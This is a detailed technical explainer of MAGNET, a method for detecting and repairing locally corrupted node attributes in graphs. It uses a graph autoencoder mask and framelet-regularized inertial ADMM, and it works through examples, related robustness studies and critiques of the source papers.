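This explanation is incomplete, because Gaussian rows are far apart too. With 500 features, two of them are typically about 32 apart, while PubMed's weights never exceed about 1.3. Another possible reason is that each node's random row is distinctive enough to act as a label. Linked nodes have similar mixtures of rows after message passing, so the GCN can learn which parts of the graph belong to which class. Real rows are more alike and would work less well as labels.

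Attribute injection also gives papers real rows that belong to other papers, but it changes only some of the papers. If the PubMed result carries over to partial corruption, tests with Gaussian replacement understate the damage that plausible false records can do.

### Noise at every node

Corrupting every node's attributes at test time can do surprisingly little harm. In *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on clean text attributes, fixed their weights and added Gaussian noise to every node's attributes. These were 768 numbers per node, computed by a language model from the node's text. The noise increased in five steps, from 0.1 to 2.0 times each feature's normal spread.

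At the highest level, the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, lost an average of only 1.29 points across Citeseer, PubMed, Wiki-CS and DBLP, a network of computer-science publications. Its average accuracy was still 74.0%. The large losses were among graph foundation models, which train on many graphs in advance so that users can adapt them to new ones:

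| Model | Type | Average loss at the highest noise level |
|---|---|---|
| OFA | Foundation model | 11.98 points |
| GIT | Foundation model | 9.47 points |
| UniGraph2 | Foundation model | 5.23 points |
| GAT | Supervised GNN | 1.29 points |

GIT's loss varied greatly between datasets. LLaGA, a foundation model built around a large language model, was more stable under this noise, so not all foundation models share the weakness. The comparison does not isolate a cause because the models differ in training, number of layers and how they turn a classification problem into a prediction.

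Cancellation helps explain why noise twice as large as the normal spread could hurt GAT so little. In the four-neighbour graph, two rounds of averaging reduce the standard deviation of independent noise to 29% of its original value. The classifier then combines hundreds of features, which cancels more of the noise. Local corruption does not cancel this way, and in the MAGNET tests it could also distort training. The loss of 1.29 points here and the loss of 12.20 points on Cora therefore measure different things, and the smaller loss does not mean that newer models have solved the problem of local corruption.

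Noise that shifts attributes in the same direction at every node does not cancel either. Goel, Moriano and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks*, using synthetic graphs of 1,000 nodes in which the models had to recover groups of densely linked nodes. They added noise to the attributes and varied either its mean, from 0 to 4, or its standard deviation, from 1 to 20. Raising the mean reduced GAT's score, which measures similarity to the true groups, by 78% on average. Raising the standard deviation reduced it by 42.5%. The score of GraphSAGE, which combines each node's own representation with a summary of sampled neighbours, fell by 64% to 79% when the mean was raised and by 29% to 39% when the standard deviation was raised.

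Averaging leaves a common shift unchanged in a graph where every node has the same number of neighbours, which fits these results. The GCN's score also depended on the structure of the graph. On a scale from 0 to 1, it stayed above 0.4 when the groups were well separated, even with the largest shift, but fell below 0.2 when many edges crossed between groups.

### Shuffled attributes and the choice of model

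Lapenna and De Bacco corrupted 50% and then 100% of nodes in seven real networks, including Cora and Citeseer. They shuffled the entries within each chosen node's row, using a different order for each node. A Cora paper with 18 words would still have 18, but they would be random words from the whole vocabulary. About 36 entries would be wrong, as many as in the earlier example of a copied row. Unlike the words in a copied row, the new words need not make sense together.

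The task was to predict missing edges, measured by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a real edge above a pair of unlinked nodes. GAT and H2GCN, a model designed for heterophilic graphs, were the most sensitive overall. Two graph autoencoders were less sensitive, except on the heterophilic networks Wisconsin and Chameleon. Statistical models that rely mainly on the edges were more robust than any of the neural networks. These losses in edge prediction cannot be converted into losses of classification accuracy.

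GAT was among the most fragile models in this study but lost little performance in the tests by Guo and colleagues. Lapenna and De Bacco suggest that false attributes distort GAT's attention scores, which would give the wrong neighbours more weight. The problem was worst in two biological networks with only 50 and 9 features per node, where few correct values can offset the false ones. Guo and colleagues used 768 features, a different task and a different kind of noise.

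## Locating corrupted entries with a graph autoencoder

MAGNET looks for false attributes by predicting every entry of X and marking those that don't match their predictions. The predictions come from a graph autoencoder, a network that compresses node attributes using the graph and then reconstructs them. The autoencoder needs no class labels or examples of corruption.

*Rethinking Reconstruction-based Graph-Level Anomaly Detection* (2024) explains that the original graph autoencoder, which Kipf and Welling introduced in 2016, rebuilds a graph's edges. Other graph autoencoders rebuild the node attributes. MAGNET needs one that rebuilds attributes, because a false word in a paper's attributes does not change the edges.

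### From attributes to mask

The procedure has five steps:

1. A GCN turns the observed attributes and the edges into a short code for each node: Z = GCN(X, A).
2. A feed-forward network (FFN), which works on each node's code separately and does not use the edges, turns the codes back into a matrix the size of X: X′ = FFN(Z).
3. Training adjusts the weights of both networks to minimise the total squared error, which is the sum of (Xᵢⱼ − X′ᵢⱼ)² over all nodes and features.
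4. After training, the program computes the reconstruction error |Xᵢⱼ − X′ᵢⱼ| of each entry.
5. It compares each error with a threshold τ. The mask entry Mᵢⱼ is 0 if the error is greater than τ, and 1 otherwise.

Zhou and colleagues gave the autoencoder two encoding layers and two decoding layers. They trained it for 1,000 passes over the data on Cora and 10,000 on OGB-arxiv. The autoencoder added little running time. MAGNET took about 12 seconds longer on Cora, and about five minutes longer on OGB-arxiv, than a version that was given the true mask and so didn't need the autoencoder.

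The method depends on compression. *ADA-GAD* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which uses a similar detector, encodes the 1,433 attribute entries of each Cora paper in 64 numbers. A code that short cannot store each word separately, so the network has to rely on regularities, such as words that tend to occur together or that linked papers share. If a paper and its neighbours contain "prior" and "posterior", the decoder can predict "Bayesian" without the code storing it. Storing a word that fits no regularity would take up space in the code and help with only one entry, so training tends to leave it out, and its reconstruction error stays high.

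### M = 1 means trusted

In this convention, an M value of 0 marks an entry for repair. Zhou and colleagues reverse the convention once, when they explain their plots of the masks and write that Mᵢⱼ is 1 where the clean and corrupted values differ.

The formula for the repair shows which reading the method needs. The repair looks for a new matrix U, and one part of the quantity that it minimises is

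½ ‖M ⊙ (U − X)‖²,

where ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. This term penalises differences between the repaired value and the observed one. Suppose the observed entry is 1 and the repair proposes 0.1. If M is 1, the change costs ½ × 0.9² = 0.405. If M is 0, the change costs nothing, and the repair can replace the observed value freely. M = 0 must therefore mark the suspicious entries. With the opposite reading, the repair would preserve the values it suspects and re-estimate all the others.

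The same convention applies to the version of MAGNET that Zhou and colleagues ran without a detector. They gave it a matrix of ones, which marked every entry as trusted.

### Four entries at τ = 0.1

To see what the threshold does, suppose the autoencoder's prediction for a word is a weighted average rather than the output of a trained network. In the four-neighbour graph, two rounds of message passing give a weight of 0.20 to a paper's own value, 0.08 to each neighbour's value and 0.04 to the value of each of the 12 papers two steps away. A paper could then have the following four entries.

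| Entry | Observed value | Prediction | Error | M | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False one: an injected word that no paper within two steps uses | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | Yes |
| False zero: a deleted word that two neighbours and three papers two steps away use | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 | Yes |
| Genuine common word: all four neighbours and ten papers two steps away use it | 1 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1 | Yes |
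| Genuine rare word: no paper within two steps uses it | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 | No |

The rare word and the injected word have exactly the same numbers, so no value of τ can separate them. A trained autoencoder has slightly more information. If the rest of the paper is genuine, its code reflects the right topic, and the decoder may predict a higher value for a rare word from that topic than for a word from a different field. But the rare word is trusted only if its prediction is at least 0.9.

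The mask flags the false zero only because enough nearby papers use the missing word. The prediction has to exceed 0.1. One neighbour and one paper two steps away that use the word would give 0.12, which is enough. One neighbour alone would give 0.08, and the false zero would go undetected.

For attributes of 0 or 1, a threshold of 0.1 flags a 1 when the prediction is below 0.9 and a 0 when the prediction is above 0.1. If the prediction is between 0.1 and 0.9, the mask flags the entry whether the observed value is 0 or 1. A flag in that range means that the prediction is uncertain, which is weaker than evidence that the observed value is wrong. Raising the threshold τ to 0.5 would remove only the flags with errors of 0.5 or less, including the correct flag on the false zero in the table.

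### Scoring entries and scoring nodes

Most anomaly detectors of this kind produce one score per node. Kaize Ding and colleagues' DOMINANT, from 2019, is the standard example. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Graph Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (2021), it rebuilds both the edges and the attributes, then scores each node by its contribution to the total error. He and colleagues use the formula

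sᵢ = (1 − γ) ‖aᵢ − aᵢ′‖₂ + γ ‖xᵢ − xᵢ′‖₂,

where aᵢ is the node's row of the adjacency matrix, aᵢ′ and xᵢ′ are the rebuilt rows, and γ sets the balance between edges and attributes. Nodes with the highest scores count as anomalies. Recent detectors such as *TERGAD* (2026) and *FoundAna* (2026) still score nodes by reconstruction error, and *FoundAna* also uses a two-layer feed-forward network to rebuild the attributes.

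A score per node suits a fraud investigator, who needs to know which accounts to examine. It is less useful for repair, because it does not identify which of a paper's 1,433 entries to replace. It can also miss a paper with only a few corrupted entries. Suppose a genuine paper has a total squared error of 12, and someone adds one false word that the autoencoder predicts at 0.02. The total rises to about 13, which is probably well within the normal range, even though the false entry's error is 0.98.

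Judging each entry separately discards some evidence, though. If every word in a paper matches its neighbours poorly, the whole row is probably corrupted, whereas one odd word in an otherwise typical paper is more likely to be genuine. MAGNET's threshold treats both cases the same when the entries have equal errors. A detector could consider both entry and row errors, for example by using a lower τ in rows with a high total error.

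Sparse attributes are another difficulty. Berahmand, Forouzandeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *AC2L-GAD* that reconstruction-based detectors are highly sensitive to sparse attributes and noise, and often cannot handle varied kinds of anomaly. In Cora, about 98.7% of entries are 0, so an autoencoder that outputs 0 everywhere already gets that share of the matrix right. Training has to improve on that using the few nonzero entries, which describe what a paper is about.

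### How many corrupted entries the mask finds

Zhou and colleagues tested the mask on Cora after attribute injection, with τ = 0.1. It flagged about 60% of the corrupted entries, a recall they consider a reliable basis for the repair. They also plotted masks for Citeseer, PubMed, Coauthor-CS and Wiki-CS under injection, but none for Metattack, so the 60% doesn't measure how well the autoencoder finds gradient-guided edits.

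Precision, the share of flagged entries that are truly corrupted, is unknown. Each plot puts the true mask next to a "conditional" mask, which shows flags only on entries that really are corrupted, so readers can see hits and misses but not false alarms. The counts that Zhou and colleagues give for different thresholds also cover only hits and misses.

False alarms could easily outnumber hits, because nearly all entries are correct. In the earlier example, where 10% of Cora's papers receive a copied row, about 9,800 entries are wrong, so 60% recall means about 5,900 hits.

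| Share of correct entries flagged by mistake | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,900 | 60% |
| 1% | 39,000 | 13% |
| 5% | 194,000 | 3% |

All three masks would produce the same conditional plot.

A recall of 60% is also less impressive than it appears, because flagging every 1 in the matrix can match it without an autoencoder. This rule finds all the false 1s and none of the false 0s, so its recall is the share of wrong entries that are false 1s. That share is 50% if the target and the donor each have 18 words and share none, and 65% if the donor has 30 words, four of them shared with an 18-word target. If a tenth of the papers were corrupt, the rule's precision would be only about 10% to 14%, but the published plots would not show this.

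MAGNET's real mask is probably much better than this rule. On Cora, repair with the autoencoder's mask led to about the same accuracy as repair with the true mask. If the autoencoder's mask had flagged every word in every paper, the repair could have used only the zeros and would have had almost nothing from which to rebuild the text. This evidence is indirect, but anyone with the true mask could settle the question by computing recall separately for false ones and false zeros and counting the false alarms.

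### Finding long papers instead of false ones

Attribute injection favours donors with many words, as the example of three candidate donors showed, so a high word count is a strong clue that a node was corrupted. In *Unsupervised Graph Outlier Detection*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022) used the same procedure, with k = 50 candidates, to inject attributes into Cora, Citeseer, PubMed and the social network Flickr. They ranked the nodes by the length of the attribute vector, ‖xᵢ‖₂, which for zeros and ones is the square root of the number of words. This ranking ignores the edges and involves no training, but its AUC, the probability that a corrupted node ranks above a normal one, was nearly 0.98 on all four networks.

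Huang and colleagues call this data leakage, because the way experimenters create the anomalies reveals which nodes are anomalous. To catch nodes with false links as well, they also tested a baseline that combined vector length with the number of edges. It outperformed the deep-learning detectors in their comparison. The leak shrank when they used fewer candidates, and it disappeared on some networks when they replaced Euclidean distance with cosine distance. Zhou and colleagues used Euclidean distance with 100 or 500 candidates, so the leak in their data is probably at least as large.

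Reconstruction error is also likely to depend on how many words a paper has. A useless autoencoder that predicts 0.013, the overall share of ones, for every entry in Cora would have a total squared error of about 17.8 for a paper with 18 words and 29.5 for one with 30, so ranking papers by this error would be the same as ranking them by word count.

Rescaling the rows before injection does not remove the problem. *Three Revisits to Node-Level Graph Anomaly Detection* (2024) describes a version of the procedure that first divides each row by the sum of its entries. In a paper with n words, each 1 becomes 1/n, so short papers have the longest vectors. For the same target and three candidates, with 10, 18 and 30 words, the squared distances become 0.156, 0.111 and 0.074. The procedure picks the paper with 10 words instead of the one with 30, so the corrupted papers stand out because they are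 short.

A comparison by He and colleagues suggests that the graph may contribute little in such tests. They injected two kinds of anomaly into Cora in equal numbers, nodes given other nodes' attributes and nodes with altered edges. An autoencoder that used the graph reached an AUC of 70.90%, and an ordinary autoencoder without access to the edges reached 70.91%. On Amazon, a network of products, both scored 74.20%.

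An autoencoder that does not use the edges can detect altered edges only by chance, at an AUC of 50%. To average 70.91% overall, it must have scored about 92% on the nodes with false attributes. Without the edges, it cannot detect that a copied row is in the wrong place, because the same row is genuine at the node it was copied from. The score must therefore depend on some property of the rows themselves, most likely the number of words.

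These results concern scores for whole nodes and do not show how well an autoencoder finds individual entries. They do suggest a useful control for MAGNET: building the mask from an autoencoder without edges and comparing its recall with 60%. If the two recalls were close, the graph would be contributing little to detection, though it might still matter for the repair. Corrupting papers with donors of similar length would also test this.

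### Squared error, absolute error and the choice of τ

Zhou and colleagues also trained the autoencoder on the absolute error |Xᵢⱼ − X′ᵢⱼ| instead of its square. They compared the final classifier's accuracy under the two losses on seven datasets with injected attributes. Neither loss was better on every dataset, but they consider squared error the safer choice. Squared error tended to do better where attribute values were small, for example between −1 and 1, and absolute error on heterophilic graphs such as Wisconsin.

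Squared error penalizes small errors less than absolute error does. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the loss under squared error and 0.1 under absolute error. This contradicts their explanation that squared error performs better because it penalizes small errors more heavily.

A better explanation is that different predictions minimize the two losses. Suppose 30% of the papers with a certain kind of code contain a word, and the decoder has to give all of them the same prediction. Squared error is lowest at the mean, 0.3, while absolute error is lowest at the median, which is 0 because most of these papers lack the word.

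| Training loss | Best prediction | Error if the word is absent | Error if the word is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Absolute | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When trained with absolute error, the autoencoder predicts 0 for any word that fewer than half of similar papers use. In data as sparse as Cora's, that covers nearly every word. The mask would then flag most of the ones and rarely find a false zero. When the autoencoder is trained with squared error, a false zero has an error of 0.3 and is easy to flag at τ = 0.1.

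This also fits what Zhou and colleagues found when they varied the threshold τ. Under absolute error, the numbers of hits and misses barely changed, as expected if most errors are close to 0 or 1. Under squared error, the errors take many intermediate values, so the result depends heavily on τ. With a well-chosen τ, they found the squared-error mask more reliable.

Choosing τ well is harder outside an experiment, because counting hits and misses requires the true mask, which is available only when someone has corrupted the data on purpose. A user could instead choose the threshold that gives the best accuracy on labelled validation nodes, but that accuracy measures the whole system and could be highest with a mask that discards genuine rare words. Zhou and colleagues list only τ = 0.1 for their main comparison.

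No single value of τ suits every dataset, because τ is on the same scale as the attributes. If a false record raises a word's weight in PubMed from 0.05 to 0.10, even an autoencoder that predicts 0.05 exactly gives an error of only 0.05, and the mask marks the false value as reliable. A similar problem would arise in Cora if a user divided each row by its sum. The ones in an 18-word paper would become 0.056, and with predictions between 0 and 0.1, no error in that paper could reach the threshold.

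### Training on corrupted data

The autoencoder learns from the same corrupted matrix that it has to check. If it learned to reproduce that matrix perfectly, every reconstruction error would be zero, M would contain only ones, and the repair would treat every false entry as correct. If it learned nothing, it would flag every word. A useful detector has to learn enough to reproduce genuine words, but not so much that it also reproduces false ones.

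The threshold of 0.1 makes corrupted entries difficult to locate in Cora. The mask marks a genuine word as reliable only if the autoencoder's prediction for it is at least 0.9, and few words occur in 90% of the papers on any subject. To reach such high values, the autoencoder has to memorize which words a particular paper contains, which also lets it reproduce false words.

A graph autoencoder may well have enough capacity to reproduce corrupted rows. One with two encoding layers, two decoding layers and 64 hidden units has about 190,000 weights for Cora, whose papers contain only about 49,000 words in total. Rows copied from a real paper are also easier to reproduce than random noise, because their words belong together. A code that works for the original paper can also work for the copy, as long as enough of the copied row remains after message passing.

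He and colleagues call this problem "Anomaly Overfitting" and measured its effect with DOMINANT on Cora and Citeseer. They trained a detector on each of three versions of each graph, containing none, half or all of the anomalies, and tested all three detectors on the last version. The detector trained on the clean graph always performed best, regardless of the number of anomalies, and removing even half of them from the training data helped. MAGNET has to train on the fully corrupted version because the clean one is not available in practice.

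Corruption is also more common among the entries that matter most for training than across the whole matrix. If 10% of Cora's papers receive copied rows, only 0.25% of all entries are wrong. But the autoencoder learns mainly from the entries that mark a word as present, and about 10% of those are false. The assumption that corruption is sparse therefore needs to hold among these entries, not just across the whole matrix, which is almost all zeros.

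One remedy is to hide a node's own attributes from the encoder, so that the network cannot copy a false word from the node itself. *Generative and Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning for Graph Anomaly Detection* (2021) describes a detector that blanks out the node it is checking and rebuilds it only from its surroundings, an idea that masked autoencoders develop further. In the four-neighbour example, the prediction for an injected word would drop from 0.20 to 0, but so would the prediction for a genuine rare word. Hiding the node therefore reduces overfitting but does not help distinguish the two.

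He and colleagues instead tried to clean the training data. They generated many altered versions of the graph by replacing or deleting some attributes and removing some edges, and kept the smoothest versions. They trained encoders on these versions and then froze them, so that only the decoders learned from the original graph. On Cora, this raised the AUC to 84.7%, compared with 76.7% for DOMINANT. Random alterations without selection for smoothness already achieved 81.6%, so more than half of the gain did not depend on identifying the cleaner versions. Selecting smooth graphs is also a drawback when repairing individual entries, because it treats genuine rare words as anomalies.

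Abnormal graphs in the training set cause the same problem for detectors that classify entire graphs, such as molecules. *DeNoise* (2025) proposes first sorting the graphs into probably normal and probably abnormal, then relying more on the probably normal ones in training. We could apply this idea to MAGNET by training it once, removing the entries with the largest errors and training it again, but genuine rare words would be among the first entries removed.

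### Dependence on the neighbours

The method also assumes homophily in attributes, meaning that linked nodes have related attributes. Papers with the same label can still use different words, so a high share of same-class edges does not guarantee good predictions. The problem is worse in heterophilic graphs, where a correct word on a web page may be unusual among the pages it links to. A trained autoencoder can partly adapt by learning that pages with certain words tend to link to pages with certain other words, whereas the weighted average assumes that neighbours are alike.

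Even with strong homophily, a corrupted neighbour can make a correct entry look wrong, which He and colleagues call the "Homophily Trap". In the four-neighbour example, the genuine common word had a prediction of 0.92 and just passed the test. If a single neighbour loses that word through corruption, the prediction drops to 0.84, the error rises to 0.16, and the mask flags the correct entry. False words can have the same effect. If two neighbours of a paper receive the same false word, the prediction for the paper's own correct 0 is 0.16, and the mask flags it.

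Random donors will rarely give the same false word to two neighbouring papers, but a cluster of fake accounts under one person's control might well share a false attribute. If an account, its four neighbours and ten of the 12 accounts two steps away have that attribute, the prediction is 0.92, the same as for the genuine common word, so the mask marks the false entry as trusted.

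## Repairing the flagged entries

The mask identifies suspicious entries but does not supply new values for them. For that, MAGNET takes X, the graph and the mask M from the autoencoder, and computes a new attribute matrix U. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Neural Network for Local Corruption Recovery*, the preprint of the MAGNET paper, define U as the solution of

min over U of ‖νWU‖_(p,G) + ½ ‖M ⊙ (U − X)‖_(q,G)^q.

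W now denotes a framelet transform, not the learned weights of a GCN. It splits each column of U into a smooth part, which changes little across edges, and one or more detail parts, which contain the abrupt changes. The numbers in ν set the penalty on each part.

### The two terms of the objective

The right-hand term penalises changes to trusted entries only, so on its own it would let flagged entries take any value. The left-hand term penalises large detail coefficients, which arise when an entry differs sharply from those at neighbouring nodes. Minimising the two terms together therefore gives each flagged entry a value that fits the trusted values around it.

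The exponents p and q determine how the penalties grow. With p = 1 the left-hand term adds up the absolute values of the coefficients, and with p = 0 it counts the nonzero ones. With q = 2 the right-hand term squares each change to a trusted entry, and with q = 1 it takes the absolute value. The intended ranges are 0 ≤ p ≤ 1 and 1 ≤ q ≤ 2. Zhou and colleagues swap these ranges in one place, but this must be a mistake, because their experiments use only p = 0 or 1 and q = 1 or 2.

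The letter G indicates that each node's contribution is multiplied by its degree dᵢ. For p = 1 and q = 2, the objective written out in full is

Σ ν_r dᵢ |(W_r U)ᵢⱼ| + ½ Σ dᵢ Mᵢⱼ (Uᵢⱼ − Xᵢⱼ)²,

where r runs over the smooth and detail parts, i over the nodes and j over the features. In the three-paper chain, changing a trusted entry by 0.5 costs 0.125 at either end and 0.25 in the middle, where the paper has two neighbours.

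This weighting comes from DoT, an earlier repair method that Zhou, Li and colleagues designed for graphs with errors in both attributes and edges (*Graph Denoising with Framelet Regularizer*, 2021). They wanted to tolerate less error at well-connected nodes, which makes sense because errors there spread far. But the weights multiply both terms of the objective, so if every node has the same degree, the weights only scale the whole objective and the best U stays the same.

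DoT's version for attributes alone has the same two terms with p = 1 and q = 2, but no mask, so it treats every observed value as equally reliable. This suits small noise spread across all entries, but it keeps the repaired matrix close to any large false values. MAGNET's main addition is the mask, which removes this effect at the flagged entries.

The mask M also simplifies the mathematics. Zhou and colleagues started from the more general problem of finding the clean signal and a sparse error matrix E₂ together. The natural measure of sparsity is the number of nonzero entries, but minimising that number is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Because M already specifies where E₂ may be nonzero, the repair step does not have to search for those positions, but it depends on the detector having found them.

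### Smooth and detail parts of an attribute

A framelet transform works on the patterns uᵢ that make up each column x of the attribute matrix, using their graph frequencies λᵢ. MAGNET uses Haar-type filters, which Bin Dong described for graphs in 2017. They multiply each pattern by cos(λᵢ/2) to form the smooth part and by sin(λᵢ/2) to form the detail part:

W₀x = Σ cos(λᵢ/2) (uᵢᵀx) uᵢ and W₁x = Σ sin(λᵢ/2) (uᵢᵀx) uᵢ.

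| Frequency λ | Factor in the smooth part, cos(λ/2) | Factor in the detail part, sin(λ/2) | Sum of the squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.878 | 0.479 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.540 | 0.841 | 1 |

The transform is easy to undo. Applying each filter again to its own part and adding the results multiplies the pattern at each frequency λ by cos²(λ/2) + sin²(λ/2) = 1, which recovers the original signal. In matrix form, WᵀW = I. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *How Framelets Enhance Graph Neural Networks*, call a framelet system with exact reconstruction "tight", and *Decimated Framelet System on Graphs and Fast G-Framelet Transforms* (2020) gives general conditions for tightness.

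Reconstruction therefore needs no matrix inversion. Tightness also limits side effects, because shrinking the coefficients never changes the attributes by more than it changes the coefficients, measured in Euclidean distance.

The transform can split the smooth part again. For a pattern with λ = 2, the first split gives a factor of 0.540 for the smooth part and 0.841 for the detail part. A second split, with filters stretched by a factor of two, divides the 0.540 into 0.474 for a new smooth part and 0.259 for a coarser detail part. The squares of the three remaining factors still add up to 1. Zheng and colleagues use two such levels by default, which turns Cora's 3.9 million attribute entries into 11.6 million coefficients.

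The appendix to the MAGNET paper calls cos(x/2) and sin(x/2) "scaling functions", but they are the filters. *Limiting Over-Smoothing and Over-Squashing of Graph Message Passing by Deep Scattering Transforms* (2024) distinguishes scaling functions from filters and gives sin(ξ/2)/(ξ/2) as the scaling function for the smooth part. The mislabeling does not affect the fast calculation, which uses only the filters.

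### Why the smooth part carries no penalty

MAGNET sets ν to 0 for the smooth part, so the smooth coefficients are not penalised. If all the papers in a neighbourhood contain the word "Bayesian", the smooth coefficients for that word are correctly large there. Penalising them would push the word's values towards 0 across the whole neighbourhood, including any flagged entry, even if every trusted paper around it contained the word.

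Most coefficients in the detail parts, by contrast, should be small if linked papers have similar attributes, so a penalty that favours zeros removes little of value. Zheng and colleagues found support for this with a GNN that thresholds detail coefficients inside its layers. It could compress the signal to less than half its original size and still classify nodes about as well.

DoT sets the penalty for the detail parts at level l to 4^(−l−1)ν₀, so ν₀ is the only number to tune for these penalties. The finest details get ν₀/16 and the next level gets ν₀/64. MAGNET also has a setting called ν₀, for which Zhou and colleagues tried 10, 100 and 500.

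### Two linked papers, worked by hand

In the smallest possible example, two papers cite each other and nothing else. Both have degree 1, so the degree weights have no effect. The graph has only two patterns, one with equal values (λ = 0) and one with opposite values (λ = 2). The two filters become

| | Weight on paper 1 | Weight on paper 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth part at paper 1 | 0.770 | 0.230 |
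| Smooth part at paper 2 | 0.230 | 0.770 |
| Detail part at paper 1 | 0.421 | −0.421 |
| Detail part at paper 2 | −0.421 | 0.421 |

If both papers contain a word, its column is (1, 1). The smooth part is also (1, 1) and the detail part is (0, 0), so the word incurs no penalty. If only paper 1 contains the word, the column is (1, 0), the smooth part is (0.770, 0.230) and the detail part is (0.421, −0.421). Applying the smooth filter to the smooth part gives (0.646, 0.354), and applying the detail filter to the detail part gives (0.354, −0.354). These two results add up to the original column, (1, 0).

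The same graph shows how an absolute-value penalty differs from ordinary smoothing. Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *Towards Understanding Graph Neural Networks*, give the standard objective for removing noise from a graph signal, which combines the squared distance from the observed values with the smoothness energy. The table compares the solution of this objective, with both terms weighted equally, to the solution of MAGNET's objective for p = 1, q = 2 and a detail penalty of 0.2. The mask marks both papers in the graph as uncorrupted.

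| Observed values | Standard smoothing | MAGNET's objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.83 and 0.17 |
| 0.2 and 0 | 0.13 and 0.07 | 0.10 and 0.10 |

Standard smoothing removes two thirds of the difference in both cases. The framelet penalty moves each value by up to 0.17, which removes a small difference completely but leaves most of a large one. This helps against the small global noise E₁ because large genuine differences between papers mostly remain. A large false value would also remain, so the repair still needs the mask.

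### Approximating the transform with polynomials

Calculating W from its definition requires every eigenvector of the Laplacian. For PubMed, which has n = 19,717 nodes, these eigenvectors form a matrix of 389 million numbers, and finding them takes on the order of n³ operations, or several trillion.

MAGNET avoids this by replacing the two filters with Chebyshev polynomials, a standard way to approximate a smooth function over an interval. Applying a polynomial in L̃ only requires repeated multiplication by L̃, which combines each node's value with those of its direct neighbours. This takes little computation when most pairs of nodes have no edge. Polynomials of degree 2 already match the cosine and sine filters to within 0.005 for frequencies between 0 and 2.

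The approximation makes WᵀW = I slightly inaccurate. For these degree-2 polynomials, the squares add up to 1 to within about half a percent. Zhou and colleagues warn that the error can become noticeable when the degree is too low, and offer a slower gradient-descent update for that case.

The polynomial's degree also limits how far one application of W reaches. With degree 2, W combines values from up to two steps away, and applying Wᵀ afterwards extends this to four. The repair repeats both operations many times, so a flagged entry can use values from trusted papers well beyond the two steps that a two-layer GCN covers. Distant papers have little influence, but they may matter when the mask has flagged the same word in all the nearby ones.

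### The inertial ADMM loop

Minimising the two terms together is awkward because one involves coefficients that each combine values from many nodes, while the other involves individual entries. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) separates the terms by introducing a second matrix Z for the coefficients, requiring Z = WU, and updating U and Z in turn. The multiplier matrix Y accumulates the differences between WU and Z, which pushes later updates to reduce the gap. The parameter γ sets how strongly each update penalises that gap.

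MAGNET uses an inertial version, which carries part of the previous change over into the next step. One iteration has four steps:

1. Compute the coefficients WU_k + Y_k/γ and threshold the detail parts to obtain Z_(k+1).
2. Set V_(k+1) = Y_k − γZ_(k+1), then add inertia: Ṽ_(k+1) = V_(k+1) + a_k(V_(k+1) − V_k).
3. Choose the U_(k+1) that minimises ½‖M ⊙ (U − X)‖_(q,G)^q + (γ/2)‖WU + Ṽ_(k+1)/γ‖².
4. Update the multiplier: Y_(k+1) = Ṽ_(k+1) + γWU_(k+1).

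Setting a_k to 0 gives plain ADMM. Zhou and colleagues run the loop 15 times.

Thresholding is where the repair removes detail. For p = 1, the best value of each coefficient c comes from soft thresholding,

S_α(c) = sign(c) · max(|c| − α, 0),

with α = νdᵢ/γ. It sets small coefficients to 0 and moves larger ones towards 0 by α. For p = 0 the rule is hard thresholding, which sets small coefficients to 0 and leaves the others alone. Here the cut-off has to be √(2νdᵢ/γ), because keeping a coefficient costs νdᵢ whatever its size, while deleting it costs γc²/2. If νdᵢ/γ is 0.1, the cut-offs are 0.1 and 0.447.

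| Coefficient | After soft thresholding (p = 1) | After hard thresholding (p = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Hard thresholding preserves strong details at full size but discards more of the moderate ones. It also makes the result less stable, because a coefficient just below the cut-off is set to zero while one just above it is kept unchanged.

### When the loop is certain to converge

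Zhou and colleagues give a guarantee for convex objectives, provided that a_k stays between 0 and 1/3. A convex objective has no local minimum worse than the global one. With q = 1 or 2, MAGNET's objective is convex for p = 1 but not for p = 0, because a count of nonzero coefficients is not convex. The guarantee in the appendix does not cover p below 1, although the preprint's introduction describes the algorithm as provably convergent for every p from 0 to 1. A run with p = 0 may therefore converge to a poor solution or not converge at all.

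For the convex case, the appendix relies on two earlier papers. Boţ, Csetnek and Hendrich (2014), in *Inertial Douglas-Rachford splitting for monotone inclusion problems*, proved that the underlying scheme converges, and Csetnek and Boţ (2014), in *An inertial alternating direction method of multipliers*, derived an inertial ADMM from it. These results require a transform that never maps two different inputs to the same output, which holds for W because WᵀW = I. They also require that the inertial weights never decrease from one iteration to the next and stay below a fixed number less than 1.

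Another condition limits the inertia more tightly. The general algorithm has a relaxation factor that scales each step, and the larger the inertia, the smaller this factor has to be. MAGNET's loop is equivalent to a factor of 1. With that factor, the inequality from Boţ and colleagues allows a constant inertia weight of up to about 0.28, slightly less than 1/3. The 1/3 limit may come from the older work by Felipe Alvarez and Hedy Attouch that inspired MAGNET's inertial step. A user who wants the guarantee from the later papers could choose 0.25.

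Convergence describes what happens if the loop runs indefinitely, but MAGNET stops after 15 iterations. How close it gets to the limit by then depends on γ, ν and the starting values.

Convergence also does not guarantee that the objective has a unique solution. If the mask flags a word in every paper of a connected graph, any multiple of the smoothest pattern adds nothing to the objective, so minimizing it does not determine which multiple to choose.

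### Flagged and trusted entries in the update of U

For q = 2, the third step has an exact solution, which Zhou and colleagues print as

U = (M ⊙ X − WᵀṼ) / (M + γ),

with a separate division for each entry. It is easier to read after defining the graph estimate R = −WᵀṼ/γ, the matrix that results from turning the thresholded and adjusted coefficients back into attributes. The two possible values of M then give

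- M = 0: U = R
- M = 1: U = (X + γR)/(1 + γ)

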